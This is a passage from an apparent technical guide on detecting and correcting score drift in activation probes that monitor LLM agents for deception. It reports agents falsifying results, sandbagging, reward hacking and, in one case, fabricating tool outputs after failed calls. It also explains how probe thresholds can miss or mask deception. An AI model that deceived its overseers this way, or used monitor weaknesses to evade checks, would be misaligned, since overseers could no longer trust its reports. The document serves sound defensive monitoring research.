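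This calculation assumes that the threshold's original rate was exactly 1%, but an operator can only estimate that rate from a finite calibration set. Gao's test accounts for this uncertainty. If the threshold is the r-th highest of m independent calibration scores, its true false positive rate follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, and averaging the formula above over that distribution gives the corrected chance. The chance of nine or more crossings is about 0.001 if the threshold is the tenth-highest of 1,000 calibration scores, and 0.024 if it is the highest of 100. Gao used the test to show that the excess false alarms on AgentDojo were unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017).

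If the operator uses several turns per episode, the binomial formula doesn't apply, because an episode with one high score tends to have others. In Raghav's test episodes without a leak, the median episode had 23 scored turns. Independent flags at the intended 5% rate would have appeared in about 69% of these episodes, but only 59% had any, because the flags clustered.

If each episode has m turns and crossings have a correlation of ρ between turns, the variance of the crossing rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent turns. With 16 turns per episode and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 4, so 3,200 turns give only as much information about the rate as 800 independent ones.

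A bootstrap over episodes accounts for this. The operator draws as many episodes as the group contains, with replacement, keeps all the turns from each, and recalculates the crossing rate. After 1,000 repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the rates form a 95% interval. Hollinsworth and colleagues resample episodes this way. Raghav resamples whole families of episodes, because some episodes share a history or branch from the same state.

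The bootstrap fails when a group has no crossings, because every resample then gives a rate of zero. A Wilson interval is then better if each episode contributes one turn, since it stays usable for rates near 0 or 1. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) uses it for tests that mostly have 30 trials at each depth. With no crossings in 30 episodes, the Wilson interval extends to about 11%, so 30 episodes are too few to confirm a 1% false positive rate.

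An operator can miss moderate drift even with 200 episodes. Suppose the operator investigates any group with six or more crossings. A group without drift has a 1.6% chance of reaching that threshold. If the true rate tripled to 3%, the group would reach it only 56% of the time. Testing many groups also produces false warnings. With 40 groups and a 5% significance level, about two would look unusual by chance. The nine crossings in the example would still be convincing, because without drift the chance of seeing that many in at least one of 40 groups is below 1%.

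### Add labelled examples

Where labels for deceptive turns exist, the operator also computes the detection rate and AUROC for each group. An offset is the likely cause if the detection rate falls while AUROC stays the same, whereas a fall in both suggests that the probe separates honest and deceptive turns less well. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) tests how well deception prediction transfers between windows of an agent's trajectory, using 250 honest and 250 deceptive test trajectories. Its main measure is AUROC, so an offset between windows could go unnoticed.

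Detection rates need confidence intervals too. In one of Raghav's scenarios the probe caught all five leaks, but that result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 57%.

If reviewers see σ(s) as a probability, the operator should also check those probabilities against labelled turns with a reliability diagram. To make one, the operator sorts the turns into bins by predicted probability, then plots each bin's average prediction on the horizontal axis and the share of its turns that were deceptive on the vertical axis. Well-calibrated probabilities lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the probe overestimates the chance of deception.

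The Brier score is the average squared error of the predictions:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the predicted probability for turn i, and y_i is 1 if the turn is deceptive and 0 if it is honest. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of turns in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

Here n_b is the number of turns in bin b, p̄_b their average prediction and ȳ_b the share that were deceptive.

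In an invented set of 1,000 late turns, the probe gives 800 turns a 5% probability of being deceptive, and 5% of them are. It gives the other 200 a probability of 60%, but only 30% of those are deceptive. The ECE is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and the Brier score is 0.098, worse than the 0.090 from predicting 10% for every turn. Replacing 60% with 30% reduces the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.080. AUROC stays at 0.72 because the correction doesn't change the probe's ranking of the turns, which was already informative.

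Neither expected calibration error (ECE) nor the Brier score is enough alone. A probe that predicts the overall rate of deception for every turn has an ECE of zero but can't distinguish one turn from another. The Brier score depends on how common deception is. If one turn in 1,000 is deceptive, a probe that always predicts zero scores 0.001, which looks excellent. ECE is also noisy when bins are small. In a bin of 20 turns with a true deception rate of 10%, the observed rate has a standard error of almost 7 percentage points. If the labelled set has a higher proportion of deceptive turns than live traffic, the operator has to reweight the examples before computing these measures.

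### The matched-depth test

Early and late turns differ in content as well as length. The matched-depth test separates the two by placing the same exchange after short and long benign histories:

1. Choose a set of final exchanges, each consisting of a tool result and the agent's report on it. Write an honest and a deceptive version of each report.
2. Place each exchange after histories of, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 tokens, using several histories of each length from the same environment.
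3. Replay the transcripts and score only the tokens of the final report, so that the aggregation rule covers the same tokens each time.
4. Subtract each report's score after the short history from its score after the long one.

If the honest and deceptive versions' scores change by the same amount, the longer history causes an offset. Suppose instead that the average honest score rises from −4 to −3.5 and the average deceptive score falls from 0 to −1.5. The gap has shrunk from 4 to 2, so the probe has lost separation if the scores within each class vary as much as before. If the deceptive version now scores below the honest one, the order has reversed.

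The final exchange must be identical in every version of the transcript, because rewording it to fit a longer history could itself affect the probe's scores. *Latent Undertow* reports that about three ordinary typos per message lowered a prompt-injection probe's detection rate by 12.0 percentage points at a 1% false positive rate, and recalibration alone could not recover the loss.

Each history must also have the intended length. *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures delusion-linked behaviour in chatbots, puts a set number of earlier messages before the same stretch of conversation. It excludes samples with too few earlier messages, because including them would mix short histories into the results for long ones.

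Comparing histories of the same length but different content separates the effect of length from that of earlier mistakes. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) used this design to measure task success. As depth increased, Llama-3.1-8B's success rate fell from 0.700 to 0.543 when the researchers supplied a correct history, but to 0.174 when the model continued from its own history. Most of the decline therefore came from accumulated errors. Both versions had the same prompt at the first depth, so any difference there would have revealed a mistake in the setup. An operator can easily run the same check by replaying one exchange twice with identical histories.

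The matched-depth test is artificial because the agent did not write the final report after the history that now precedes it. The test also covers only the histories the operator chose, so a set of routine coding sessions would not reveal a reversal like the one role-play caused in Gemma 3.

### Later turns contain different behaviour

In ordinary traffic, a probe's scores may rise with turn number because later turns contain more of the behaviour it should detect. *Omission Constraints Decay* found that agents in long conversations increasingly broke rules about what not to do, while continuing to follow rules about what to do.

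Late turns also come from a different set of episodes than early turns, because only tasks that are long or going badly reach turn 40. Comparing early and late turns from the same long episodes removes this difference. Comparing turns with similar token depth helps separate the effect of length from other changes. *ProgramDistill* (2026) compared coding-agent runs with similar prompt lengths and found that success still fell with task depth, by 58.4 percentage points in the band from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens.

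Raghav's comparison within the same scenario and round controls for differences in position. It averages the AUROCs of these groups, giving each group g a weight proportional to its number of positive turns n_g⁺:

AUROC = Σ_g (n_g⁺ / Σ_h n_h⁺) AUROC_g

A score that depends only on the scenario and round gets a within-group AUROC of exactly 0.5. A text monitor on gpt-oss-20b had an AUROC of 0.86 across all turns but 0.40 within groups. It had detected the pressure on the agent, which made leaks more likely but was the same for every turn in a group.

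The method uses only groups that contain both leaking and non-leaking turns. For the Qwen3-32B test episodes, that left 457 of 1,825 turns, including all 38 leaks. The method never compares scores from different rounds, so it cannot detect offsets between them. It is suitable for measuring separation, but the operator still needs the crossing counts to measure false positives.

Another remedy is to remove step-number information from the activations. For activation x at step t, the simplest version is

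x′ = x − c(t − t̄), with c = Cov(x, t)/Var(t)

Here t̄ is the average step number, and c is the average change in the activation per step. On the data used to estimate c, no linear function of x′ predicts the step number better than a constant. For a frozen linear probe, using x′ is equivalent to subtracting a straight-line trend from the scores.

*Goal-Drift Probes* applied a linear removal of this kind to a probe that predicts an agent's failure three steps ahead in the household simulation ALFWorld. The probe's AUROC was 0.989 before the removal and at least 0.939 at every layer afterwards, so most of its signal did not depend on a linear trend with step number.

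The operator should verify the removal by training a new linear probe to predict the step number on held-out data. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used the same kind of check and found that erasing a property reduced the share of its variance that a linear probe could explain from 90% to about zero. After one more attention step, however, the property was almost as easy to read as before, so the removal has to happen at the layer that the probe reads.

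Removing a linear trend can leave curved trends behind. It can also remove real signal if deception becomes more common as episodes continue. It is therefore better used to check whether a result depends on turn number than as an automatic correction.

### What unlabelled traffic cannot show

Without labels, an operator can see that scores have changed but not whether the probe still separates honest from deceptive turns. In the earlier invented example where the probe lost separation, detection fell from 95% to 37%. If one turn in 1,000 is deceptive, that drop lowers the overall alarm rate only from 1.09% to 1.04%. Detecting this change reliably would take about half a million independent turns from before the drop and another half a million from after it.

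A reversal is just as hard to see if only the deceptive scores move. Reviewing alarms helps establish how many are false, but it doesn't reveal deception that scores below the threshold. To estimate how many cases the probe misses, reviewers also need to label a random sample of turns that raised no alarm, or the operator has to insert known deceptive examples.

| Observed pattern | Likely form of drift | How to check |
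|---|---|---|
| The benign median and upper percentiles move by the same amount, and AUROC within the group is steady | Offset | In the matched-depth test, honest and deceptive versions change equally |
| AUROC is high within each group but low when groups are pooled | Different offsets in different groups | Compare the benign medians of the groups |
| The benign upper percentiles rise but the median does not | Lost separation, or an offset in a few kinds of turn | Split the group by preceding event, then compute AUROC with labels |
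| Benign scores are steady, but detection and AUROC fall | Lost separation | In the matched-depth test, the gap between honest and deceptive versions shrinks |
| AUROC in a group is below 0.5, and its interval excludes 0.5 | Reversal | In the matched-depth test, deceptive versions score below honest ones |
| Crossings increase with turn number, but scores in the matched-depth test do not change | Possibly none: content or behaviour may have changed | Label the flagged turns and compare within the same scenario and round |
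| Unlabelled scores are steady | Unknown: lost separation and reversal remain possible | Label a random sample or insert known deceptive examples |

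## Recalibrating scores on agent traffic

An operator who finds drift can often leave the probe unchanged and adjust only how the alarm uses its scores. Most of these repairs apply an increasing function to the scores of each group of turns. This can restore a false positive rate or make probabilities accurate, but it keeps the scores within a group in the same order, so it cannot restore lost separation within the group.

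### What a new threshold restores

In the earlier invented example, benign scores had a mean of −4, deceptive scores a mean of 0, and both a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that late in an episode the benign mean is −3, the deceptive mean is 0.5, and both standard deviations are 1.5. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, so the 1% threshold for late turns is

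−3 + 2.326 × 1.5 = 0.49

| Turns | Threshold | False positive rate (turns) | Detection rate (turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −1.67 | 1% | 95% |
| Late | −1.67 (unchanged) | 19% | 93% |
| Late | 0.49 | 1% | 50% |
| Late | −1.97 | 25% | 95% |

The old threshold still catches most deception late in an episode but flags almost one benign turn in five. The new threshold removes those false alarms but misses half of the deception. The gap between the mean scores of deceptive and benign turns has shrunk from 4 standard deviations to 2.3, which lowers AUROC from 0.998 to 0.95.

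A new threshold helps most when a probe's scores still separate the two classes on agent traffic. Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, score a response by how far its activation lies from those of responses that follow an organisation's rules. They set the threshold on synthetic data, mostly single-turn exchanges, and applied it to agent trajectories from τ-bench. On these, AUROC was 0.87, but the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 0.67. Refitting the threshold on labelled trajectories raised F1 to 0.79 with two trajectories, 0.86 with 14 and 0.87 with 50.

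So few examples were enough partly because the team's standard method picks the threshold that maximises the detection rate minus the false positive rate. That threshold falls between the two classes, where scores are plentiful. A threshold set for a 1% false positive rate depends on the rare high scores of benign turns, so it needs far more data.

### Splitting the calibration set by task

The calibration set should consist of whole agent episodes that the operator did not use to train the probe. It needs long episodes, failed tool calls and honest reports of failure, because a threshold set only on smooth episodes will be too low for difficult ones. The steps are:

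1. Put all episodes that share a task into one family, including reruns, variants and branches from a common history.
2. Assign each family as a whole to probe training, calibration or testing.
3. Fit the threshold or score mapping on the calibration families.
4. Measure the error rates once on the test families.

With AgentDecept, for example, an operator should split the data by original task, keeping each task's variants and pressure-free counterparts in the same set. Splitting by row would put turns from the same episode in both the calibration and test sets, so the test would measure how well the calibration works on episodes already used to fit it.

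Calibrating a probe on its own training episodes can greatly increase false positives. Raghav set one threshold this way, aiming to flag about 5% of episodes in which the agent never leaked the secret, but it flagged 29% of such test episodes.

Overlap between training and test data is not always so harmful. In the refusal data that Gao used, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set. At the threshold for a 5% budget, the activation probe's detection rate was 70.7% on the 762 unseen requests and 71.9% on the full set. A clean split also doesn't guarantee that a threshold will transfer. In the AgentDojo test, Gao kept the user tasks separate, and false positive rates still overshot their target.

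### Subtracting a group's mean and dividing by its deviation

Where benign scores differ between groups of turns, an operator can express each score relative to its own group:

z = (s − m_g) / d_g

Here m_g and d_g are the mean and standard deviation of benign scores in group g, such as all turns after a tool result in one environment. The method requires benign scores from every group but no examples of deception. In the invented example, a single threshold of z = 2.326 gives a 1% false positive rate for both early and late turns. The detection rate is still 95% for early turns and 50% for late turns.

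Normalisation can raise the AUROC of pooled traffic, because it removes offsets between groups, but it leaves the AUROC within each group unchanged. It also relies on benign scores having a similarly shaped distribution in every group. If one group's benign scores include more extreme values than a normal distribution would, more than 1% of its benign turns will have a normalised score above 2.326.

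A few extreme values can distort the mean and standard deviation. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of agents' social behaviour in games, reduces this distortion in its evaluation scores by subtracting the median and dividing by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from the median. For normally distributed scores, the standard deviation is about 1.48 times the MAD.

The closest test on activations supports grouping but not this exact formula. Rachmil and colleagues raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.84 on DynaBench, a benchmark of dialogues under company rules, by estimating benign statistics separately for each category of rule. They also re-estimated how the dimensions of the activations vary together, which can change the order of scores within a category.

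Normalising activations instead of scores has shown little benefit for linear probes. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) moved probes from one language model to another and normalised the activations with statistics from the new model. In a small check, the normalisation changed a linear probe's AUROC by about one point at most and didn't improve detection at a low false positive rate. This is unsurprising because subtracting a different mean from the activations only adds a constant to all of a linear probe's scores.

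### Benign percentiles

A percentile mapping makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It compares a score with the n benign calibration scores from the same group:

p(s) = (1 + number of benign scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

The alarm goes off when p(s) is 0.01 or less. The mapping needs only benign turns, but many of them. With 50 calibration scores, p(s) can't fall below 1/51, or about 2%, so no turn could set off the alarm. All scores above the highest calibration score also get the same p(s), so the operator needs to keep the raw scores to tell extreme cases apart.

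A percentile only describes how unusual a score is in the reference traffic. In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) built a probe to detect agents that secretly encode confidential data. They set its threshold at the 98.5th percentile of 500 ordinary chat replies and kept that threshold for later tests. On harmless tasks that involved encoding, the false positive rate was 0% with Qwen-7B, 18.8% with Mistral-7B and 100% with Phi-3.5, which could not have been predicted from the reference replies.

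### Platt scaling

To turn a score into a probability, an operator has to estimate

m(s) = Pr(deceptive | score = s)

from labelled turns. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on correcting estimates based on imperfect measurements, proves that replacing each score with its true m(s) gives perfectly calibrated probabilities. Platt scaling assumes that this function has the form

p = σ(as + b)

The operator finds a and b by logistic regression with the score as the only input. Some sources, including *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026), write the formula with the opposite signs, so some code may return a negative slope for a working probe.

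The formula is exact if honest and deceptive scores are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation d. With equal numbers of each class and means μ₀ (honest) and μ₁ (deceptive), the values are

a = (μ₁ − μ₀)/d² and b = (μ₀² − μ₁²)/(2d²)

In the invented example, a is 4 and b is 8 for early turns, while a is 1.56 and b is 1.94 for late turns. If both classes are equally common, a score of −1.67 means a 79% chance of deception in an early turn but 34% in a late one. The smaller slope, a, also shows that the scores separate the classes less well in late turns. A negative slope would show that deceptive turns tend to score lower than honest ones.

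*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports a strong correction of this kind, though not for an activation probe. In one group of decisions, the model's median reported confidence was 0.999. The correction, fitted on the logit of the confidence, had a slope of 0.25 and an intercept of −0.45, which lowers a confidence of 0.999 to 0.78.

Platt scaling needs labelled turns of both classes, but it fits only two parameters. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for tool-using agents, uses it for a risk score because the calibration set was small. The method fails if the true relation between score and probability is not a single S-shaped curve. If deceptive scores vary more than honest ones, for example, a very low score can also indicate deception, and Platt scaling will miss this.

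### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of deception. It works as follows:

1. Sort the labelled turns by score and give each the value 1 if it is deceptive and 0 if it is honest.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, merge the two and replace both with their average.
3. Repeat, averaging over whole merged blocks, until the values never fall.

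If six turns are sorted by score and their labels are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the method assigns them probabilities of 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Its main weakness is that two deceptive turns at the top, as here, are enough for it to give every higher score a probability of 100%.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) sets a minimum of 200 calibration cases for isotonic regression. When deception is rare, the number of deceptive cases matters more than the total. If one turn in 1,000 is deceptive, 200 random turns will usually contain none, and isotonic regression will then assign every turn a probability of zero. Even AgentDecept's probe test had only 37 episodes with falsification, too few to split among several groups. If deceptive turns in a group tend to score lower than honest ones, isotonic regression gives nearly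 all of that group's turns the same probability, because it cannot fit a falling curve.

### Better probabilities can leave the alarms unchanged

If the operator flags a fixed share of turns, Platt scaling with a positive slope doesn't change which turns are flagged. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) confirmed this using a threshold set to accept 80% of clean inputs. Platt scaling changed no decisions in any of 88 comparisons. With a fixed probability threshold of 0.9, Platt scaling did change decisions, and in one setting the error rate among accepted inputs fell from 7.9% to 5.4%.

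*Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) found the same for agents in ALFWorld. Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error of an agent's confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but control regret, the loss from using a threshold on the score to decide when to intervene, stayed at 0.318. On a different score that predicted failure, isotonic regression increased regret from 0.358 to 0.462. Isotonic regression fits a step function, which gives many turns the same value, so a threshold has to flag all of them or none.

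### Correcting for how common deception is

Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of honest and deceptive turns gives a turn a 90% probability of being deceptive, but only one turn in 1,000 is deceptive in deployment. If the scores within each class have kept their distributions, the operator can correct the probability with

logit(p_new) = logit(p_old) + logit(π_new) − logit(π_old)

Here logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, and π is the share of turns that are deceptive. The numbers are

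2.20 + (−6.91) − 0 = −4.71

and σ(−4.71) is about 0.9%. The odds give the same answer: a 90% reading in a balanced set means that such a score is nine times as common among deceptive turns as among honest ones. With one deceptive turn for every 999 honest ones, the odds are 9 to 999.

The same correction applies after Platt scaling if the labelled set contains extra deceptive turns. In the invented example, the correction lowers b for late turns from 1.94 to about −5. A late turn at the new threshold of 0.49 then has a 1.5% chance of being deceptive.

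The operator has to estimate the base rate from a random sample of labelled turns, and a sample of 1,000 would contain about one deceptive turn. The result depends heavily on this estimate. If the true share were one in 200, the 90% reading would mean a 4.3% chance of deception instead of 0.9%. The correction also fails if the scores within a class have drifted, because it changes only b.

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) points to established corrections for changes in class frequencies but does not test any of them on its predictors.

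### Adding context features

Instead of dividing turns into groups, an operator can add their context to the logistic regression:

logit(p) = as + b + γ·c

The list c might contain the logarithm of the token depth, the type of the preceding event and the environment, and γ contains their weights. Fitting these weights requires labelled turns of both classes in each context. A positive weight for tool errors has the same effect as lowering the threshold after one.

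The regression cannot distinguish a context that raises scores from one in which deception is more common. If most deceptive turns in the labelled data follow a tool error, the regression will assign a higher probability of deception to every honest report that follows a tool error. That probability may be well calibrated, but it increases false alarms on honest admissions of failure.

To correct only the offset, the operator can fit the context to benign scores and subtract the prediction:

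s′ = s − (α + β·c)

This works like subtracting group means, but it treats depth as continuous and needs no examples of deception. It fails if benign scores don't change linearly with the features or if their spread changes too.

Wilhelm and Kao tested the version with labels by adding context and the model's uncertainty to their activation score for reward hacking in ALFWorld. They kept all steps of an episode together when they split the data. The table shows how many risky next actions each predictor caught when it flagged the 20% of steps with the highest predicted risk.

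| Target | Activation score only | With uncertainty and context |
|---|---|---|
| Any bad action | 19.7% | 30.6% |
| Exploits | 67.9% | 60.3% |

The extra features improved results for bad actions, where the activation score alone did no better than random flagging, but made them slightly worse for exploits. Context accounts for only part of the improvement. The study's main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a predictor ranks risky steps first. For bad actions, the gain over random ranking was 0.020 with the activation score, 0.102 with uncertainty alone and 0.164 with everything combined.

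### Mapping activations back

Another repair changes the activations before they reach the frozen probe. Duan (2026) used it in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* on probes that had lost accuracy after changes to the model. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of the model, fitted a matrix A that maps new activations to old ones, and applied the probe to Ax instead of the new activation x. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

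Duan also reports that no case needed score calibration, but this is weak evidence that the thresholds still worked. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70, and neither criterion would detect a constant offset in the scores.

The matched-depth test could supply similar pairs for agents, which an operator could use to map late activations to early ones. This use is untested, and the map might remove real differences caused by the episode's history, such as whether an earlier tool result contradicts the report.

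### Weighting the calibration data

If live traffic contains the same kinds of turns as the calibration set in different proportions (covariate shift), the operator can weight the calibration turns to match. Each benign turn with context c gets the weight

w(c) = share of c in live traffic / share of c in the calibration set

The 1% threshold is the score at which the calibration turns scoring higher make up 1% of the total weight. Computing it requires scores for benign calibration turns and the context of live turns, but no labels for the live turns.

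Suppose that 900 of 1,000 benign calibration turns are early and 100 are late, but half of the live turns are late. With the invented distributions, the unweighted 1% threshold is −0.98, which would flag 4.5% of live benign turns. Weighting early turns by 0.56 and late turns by 5 moves the threshold to 0.08 and restores the 1% rate on average. The new threshold still flags 2% of late turns and almost no early ones, so separate thresholds are still necessary where each group needs its own false positive rate. Weighting also makes the threshold estimate less precise, because it reduces the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², from 1,000 turns to 360.

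When there are many context features, a classifier can estimate the weights by predicting which dataset a turn comes from. *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (2025) uses such a classifier to compare fire days in the present climate with simulated alternatives. It also measures the difference between the datasets as 2 − 4e, where e is the classifier's error rate. This measure is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it makes no errors.

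A value near 2 means that weighting will not work, because the calibration set contains almost nothing like the live traffic. For example, short chats cannot show how a probe scores the fortieth turn of a coding task, however they are weighted. Using whole activations as context will often cause the same problem, because they can make the two datasets almost perfectly distinguishable. Weighting also assumes that benign turns with the same context have the same score distribution in both datasets, and an operator can check this only by labelling some live turns.

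### Choosing the number of groups

Narrower groups fit each kind of turn more closely but contain less data. Rachmil and colleagues divided DynaBench's rules into groups and obtained F1 scores of 0.67 with one group, 0.82 with four, 0.76 with eight and 0.75 with twelve. Most of the benefit came from using more than one group, and four groups scored higher than eight or twelve.

When groups are small, error in the estimated mean can change the false positive rate. If benign scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, a mean estimated from 20 independent episodes has a standard error of 0.34. An error of that size would change a 1% false positive rate to 0.5% or 1.8%, even if the standard deviation were known exactly.

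Operators can limit this error by moving each group's mean towards the overall mean m:

m_g′ = (n_g m_g + k m) / (n_g + k)

Here n_g is the number of episodes in the group, and k controls how strongly the means of small groups are pulled towards the overall mean. If 20 episodes have a mean of −2.5, the overall mean is −3.5 and k is 30, the adjusted mean is −3.1. The comparisons in *MLPlatt* (2026), a paper on calibrating ranking models, include an existing method that adjusts each group's correction according to how much data the group has. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* does something similar with Platt scaling by pulling the slope towards 1 and the intercept towards 0, the values that would leave the probabilities unchanged. Adjustments like these can leave real drift in a small group partly uncorrected.

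### Unlabelled traffic can hide a rise in deception

Labelling benign turns takes a lot of work. Treating all recent traffic as benign avoids this, and it works if deception is much rarer than the intended false positive rate. In the invented example, if 0.1% of the late turns are deceptive, the threshold that flags 1% of all turns is 0.52, close to the correct 0.49.

Now suppose the share rises to 5%. The fixed threshold of 0.49 would flag 3.5% of turns instead of 1%, and the operator would notice. If the operator instead recalculates the threshold from the new traffic, much of the warning disappears:

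| How the 1% threshold is set for late turns | Threshold | False positive rate (turns) | Detection rate (turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled benign turns | 0.49 | 1.0% | 50% |
| All turns, median and MAD | 0.79 | 0.6% | 42% |
| All turns, mean and standard deviation | 1.09 | 0.3% | 35% |
| All turns, 99th percentile | 1.83 | 0.1% | 19% |

The percentile is the most vulnerable because deceptive turns make up most of the highest scores. It also fixes the alarm rate at 1%, however much deception there is. The AgentDecept results show that deception can be far more common than 5% when agents are under pressure.

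Normalising scores by depth or environment has the same problem if agents really do behave worse at some depths or in some environments. The operator should estimate group statistics from reviewed benign turns and update them only when new labels or a matched-depth test show that benign scores have moved. Tracking the raw scores as well keeps a rise visible.

### Which repairs have been tested on agents

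Researchers have directly tested some repairs for activation-based scores on agents, mainly new thresholds and context features. The other repairs come from general statistics or work on related problems.

| Repair | Data it needs | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Benign turns, or a few labelled turns of both classes for a threshold between them | Agent probes (Gao; Raghav) and agent trajectories (Rachmil and colleagues) |
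| Group mean and deviation | Benign turns in each group | A related method on dialogues (Rachmil and colleagues) |
| Benign percentiles | Many benign turns in each group | A chat-based threshold on other benign tasks (Revankar and colleagues) |
| Platt scaling and isotonic regression | Labelled turns of both classes | Other kinds of agent scores (*NEXUS*; *Calibration Is Not Control*) |
| Base-rate correction | An estimate of how common deception is | General statistics |
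| Context features | Labelled turns of both classes, or benign turns for the offset alone | An activation score in ALFWorld (Wilhelm and Kao) |
| Mapping activations back | Paired activations without labels | Chat prompts after model updates (Duan) |
| Weighted calibration | Benign calibration turns and unlabelled live traffic | General statistics |

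## Retraining the probe when recalibration is not enough

Recalibration cannot repair a probe that ranks deceptive turns no higher than honest ones. This problem shows up as a low AUROC among comparable turns, such as final reports that follow a tool result in the same environment. The operator then has to train a new probe or stop relying on the old one in that setting.

The operator can check whether a new probe is likely to work by training one on a small set of labelled turns from the problem environment and testing it on other tasks there. Yoo and Skapars ran a similar check on Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on role-playing had an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging, but probes trained on part of the sandbagging data reached 0.869 on the rest. The activations contained the distinction, but the first probe had learned the wrong direction. If the probe trained on the small set also fails, the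 operator should try other tokens and layers before labelling thousands more turns.

### Which tokens to score

For detecting deception in an agent's reports, the obvious tokens to train on are the ones the agent writes, since they contain the false claim. The operator should select these tokens by who produced them rather than by format. In one task, Zhang and colleagues saw GLM 5.3 FlashX write imitation tool outputs, with return identifiers, inside its own reply after the real calls had failed. A filter that drops everything formatted as a tool result would remove this fabricated evidence from the training data.

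Reasoning tokens may reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, but a probe trained on them may learn only to recognise openly stated intentions. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether probes can tell when a hint has pushed a model away from an answer it believes. Keeping the reasoning in the context raised every probe's AUROC on Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3, but the reasoning could mention the hint, which may explain part of the gain. In tests on sabotage by agents, keeping earlier reasoning made the smallest Nemotron-3 model's probes much worse. Only 5.5% of the FIBS training examples contain reasoning, so these probes had little chance to learn from it. The safest course is to train on transcripts in which reasoning is handled exactly as it is in the live system.

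Probing the last prompt token gives a score before the agent writes anything, which suits a monitor that has to block an action. Raghav's probe for leaked secrets used this token. However, the score cannot reflect a false claim that the agent has not yet written. The token also often comes right after a tool result, where Raghav's probe flagged nearly every disclosure, permitted or not. Tool results are worth scoring when the probe is meant to detect planted attacks, but for deception they mostly add text that the agent did not write.

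Another option is the follow-up question that Hollinsworth and colleagues use. Each step's score is the difference between the "No" and "Yes" versions, so an offset that context adds equally to both should cancel before calibration begins. The cancellation is only approximate with their linear probes, because they convert each score s to σ(s) before subtracting. For example, scores of +1 and −1 differ by 0.46 after conversion. If context raises both by 2, the difference falls to 0.22, although the raw scores are still 2 apart. An operator who mainly wants to cancel offsets should subtract the raw scores.

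The wording of the question also matters. On BashArena, asking about a hidden side task instead of unrequested actions raised the AUROC of the linear probes on Kimi K3 by 0.12.

### Where positive examples come from

Natural cases match deployment best, but some kinds are very rare. Zhang and colleagues' judge reached a clear verdict on 4,080 episodes across nine models. Of the deceptive episodes whose type it could determine, 343 involved falsification, 69 concealment and 2 equivocation. All the episodes came from tasks with added pressure, so ordinary traffic would probably yield fewer deceptive cases.

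Telling a model to lie produces examples quickly, but the probe may learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. FIBS includes a less direct method, in which the team generated long transcripts of an assistant behaving disreputably and then had a model write the final turn, which often contained a lie. These transcripts resemble those of an agent that has been misreporting for many turns. The team also added final turns that the model had not written, to keep the probe from using authorship as a clue.

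Synthetic dialogues can fill the remaining gaps. Zhang and colleagues wrote 12 templates, each with a user instruction, a source of pressure and checkable facts. A language model turned them into matching deceptive and honest dialogues with simulated tool results, and marked the turns and passages that mattered.

Much of FIBS consists of an earlier answer and a follow-up question about it, covering all four combinations of honest and deceptive answers. An honest admission of an earlier lie is therefore a negative example, and a false denial of the same lie is a positive one. This should help with a known failure of Apollo's probe, which fired on honest confessions. Agent data needs the same kinds of examples, such as an agent admitting in turn 12 that it never ran the tests it reported in turn 8.

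An operator with few positives should still use many negatives. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on 1 to 10 positives and either the same number of negatives or all the negatives available. When training the linear probes, they gave the rare class more weight so that the negatives would not dominate. Using all the negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam emails (1,750 negatives) and 0.055 on a benchmark of honest and dishonest answers (340 negatives). The benefit nearly disappeared with 50 to 150 positives.

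Doubling the spam positives with synthetic copies from a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse. Some of the generated emails were very similar, and the probes may have learned the generator's style. When the team applied the email probes to text messages, the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered detection at a 1% false positive rate by 3 percentage points. Neither task involves agents.

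### Tying labels to the execution record

A label should identify the false claim and what the agent could have known when it made the claim. Zhang and colleagues' judge cites evidence for each misleading report, records the turn, and notes whether the agent later corrected it. Feedback from code that runs in turn t counts as known only from turn t + 1. If an agent sends an email and writes "sent" in the same turn, before an error message arrives, the statement is false but the agent did not yet know that. Repeating the claim two turns later, after the error message has arrived, is a much better positive example.

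Labelling whole episodes is easier than labelling individual turns but adds a lot of noise. If one turn out of 16 is deceptive, an episode label marks 15 honest turns as positives, and the probe may learn to detect difficult tasks rather than deception.

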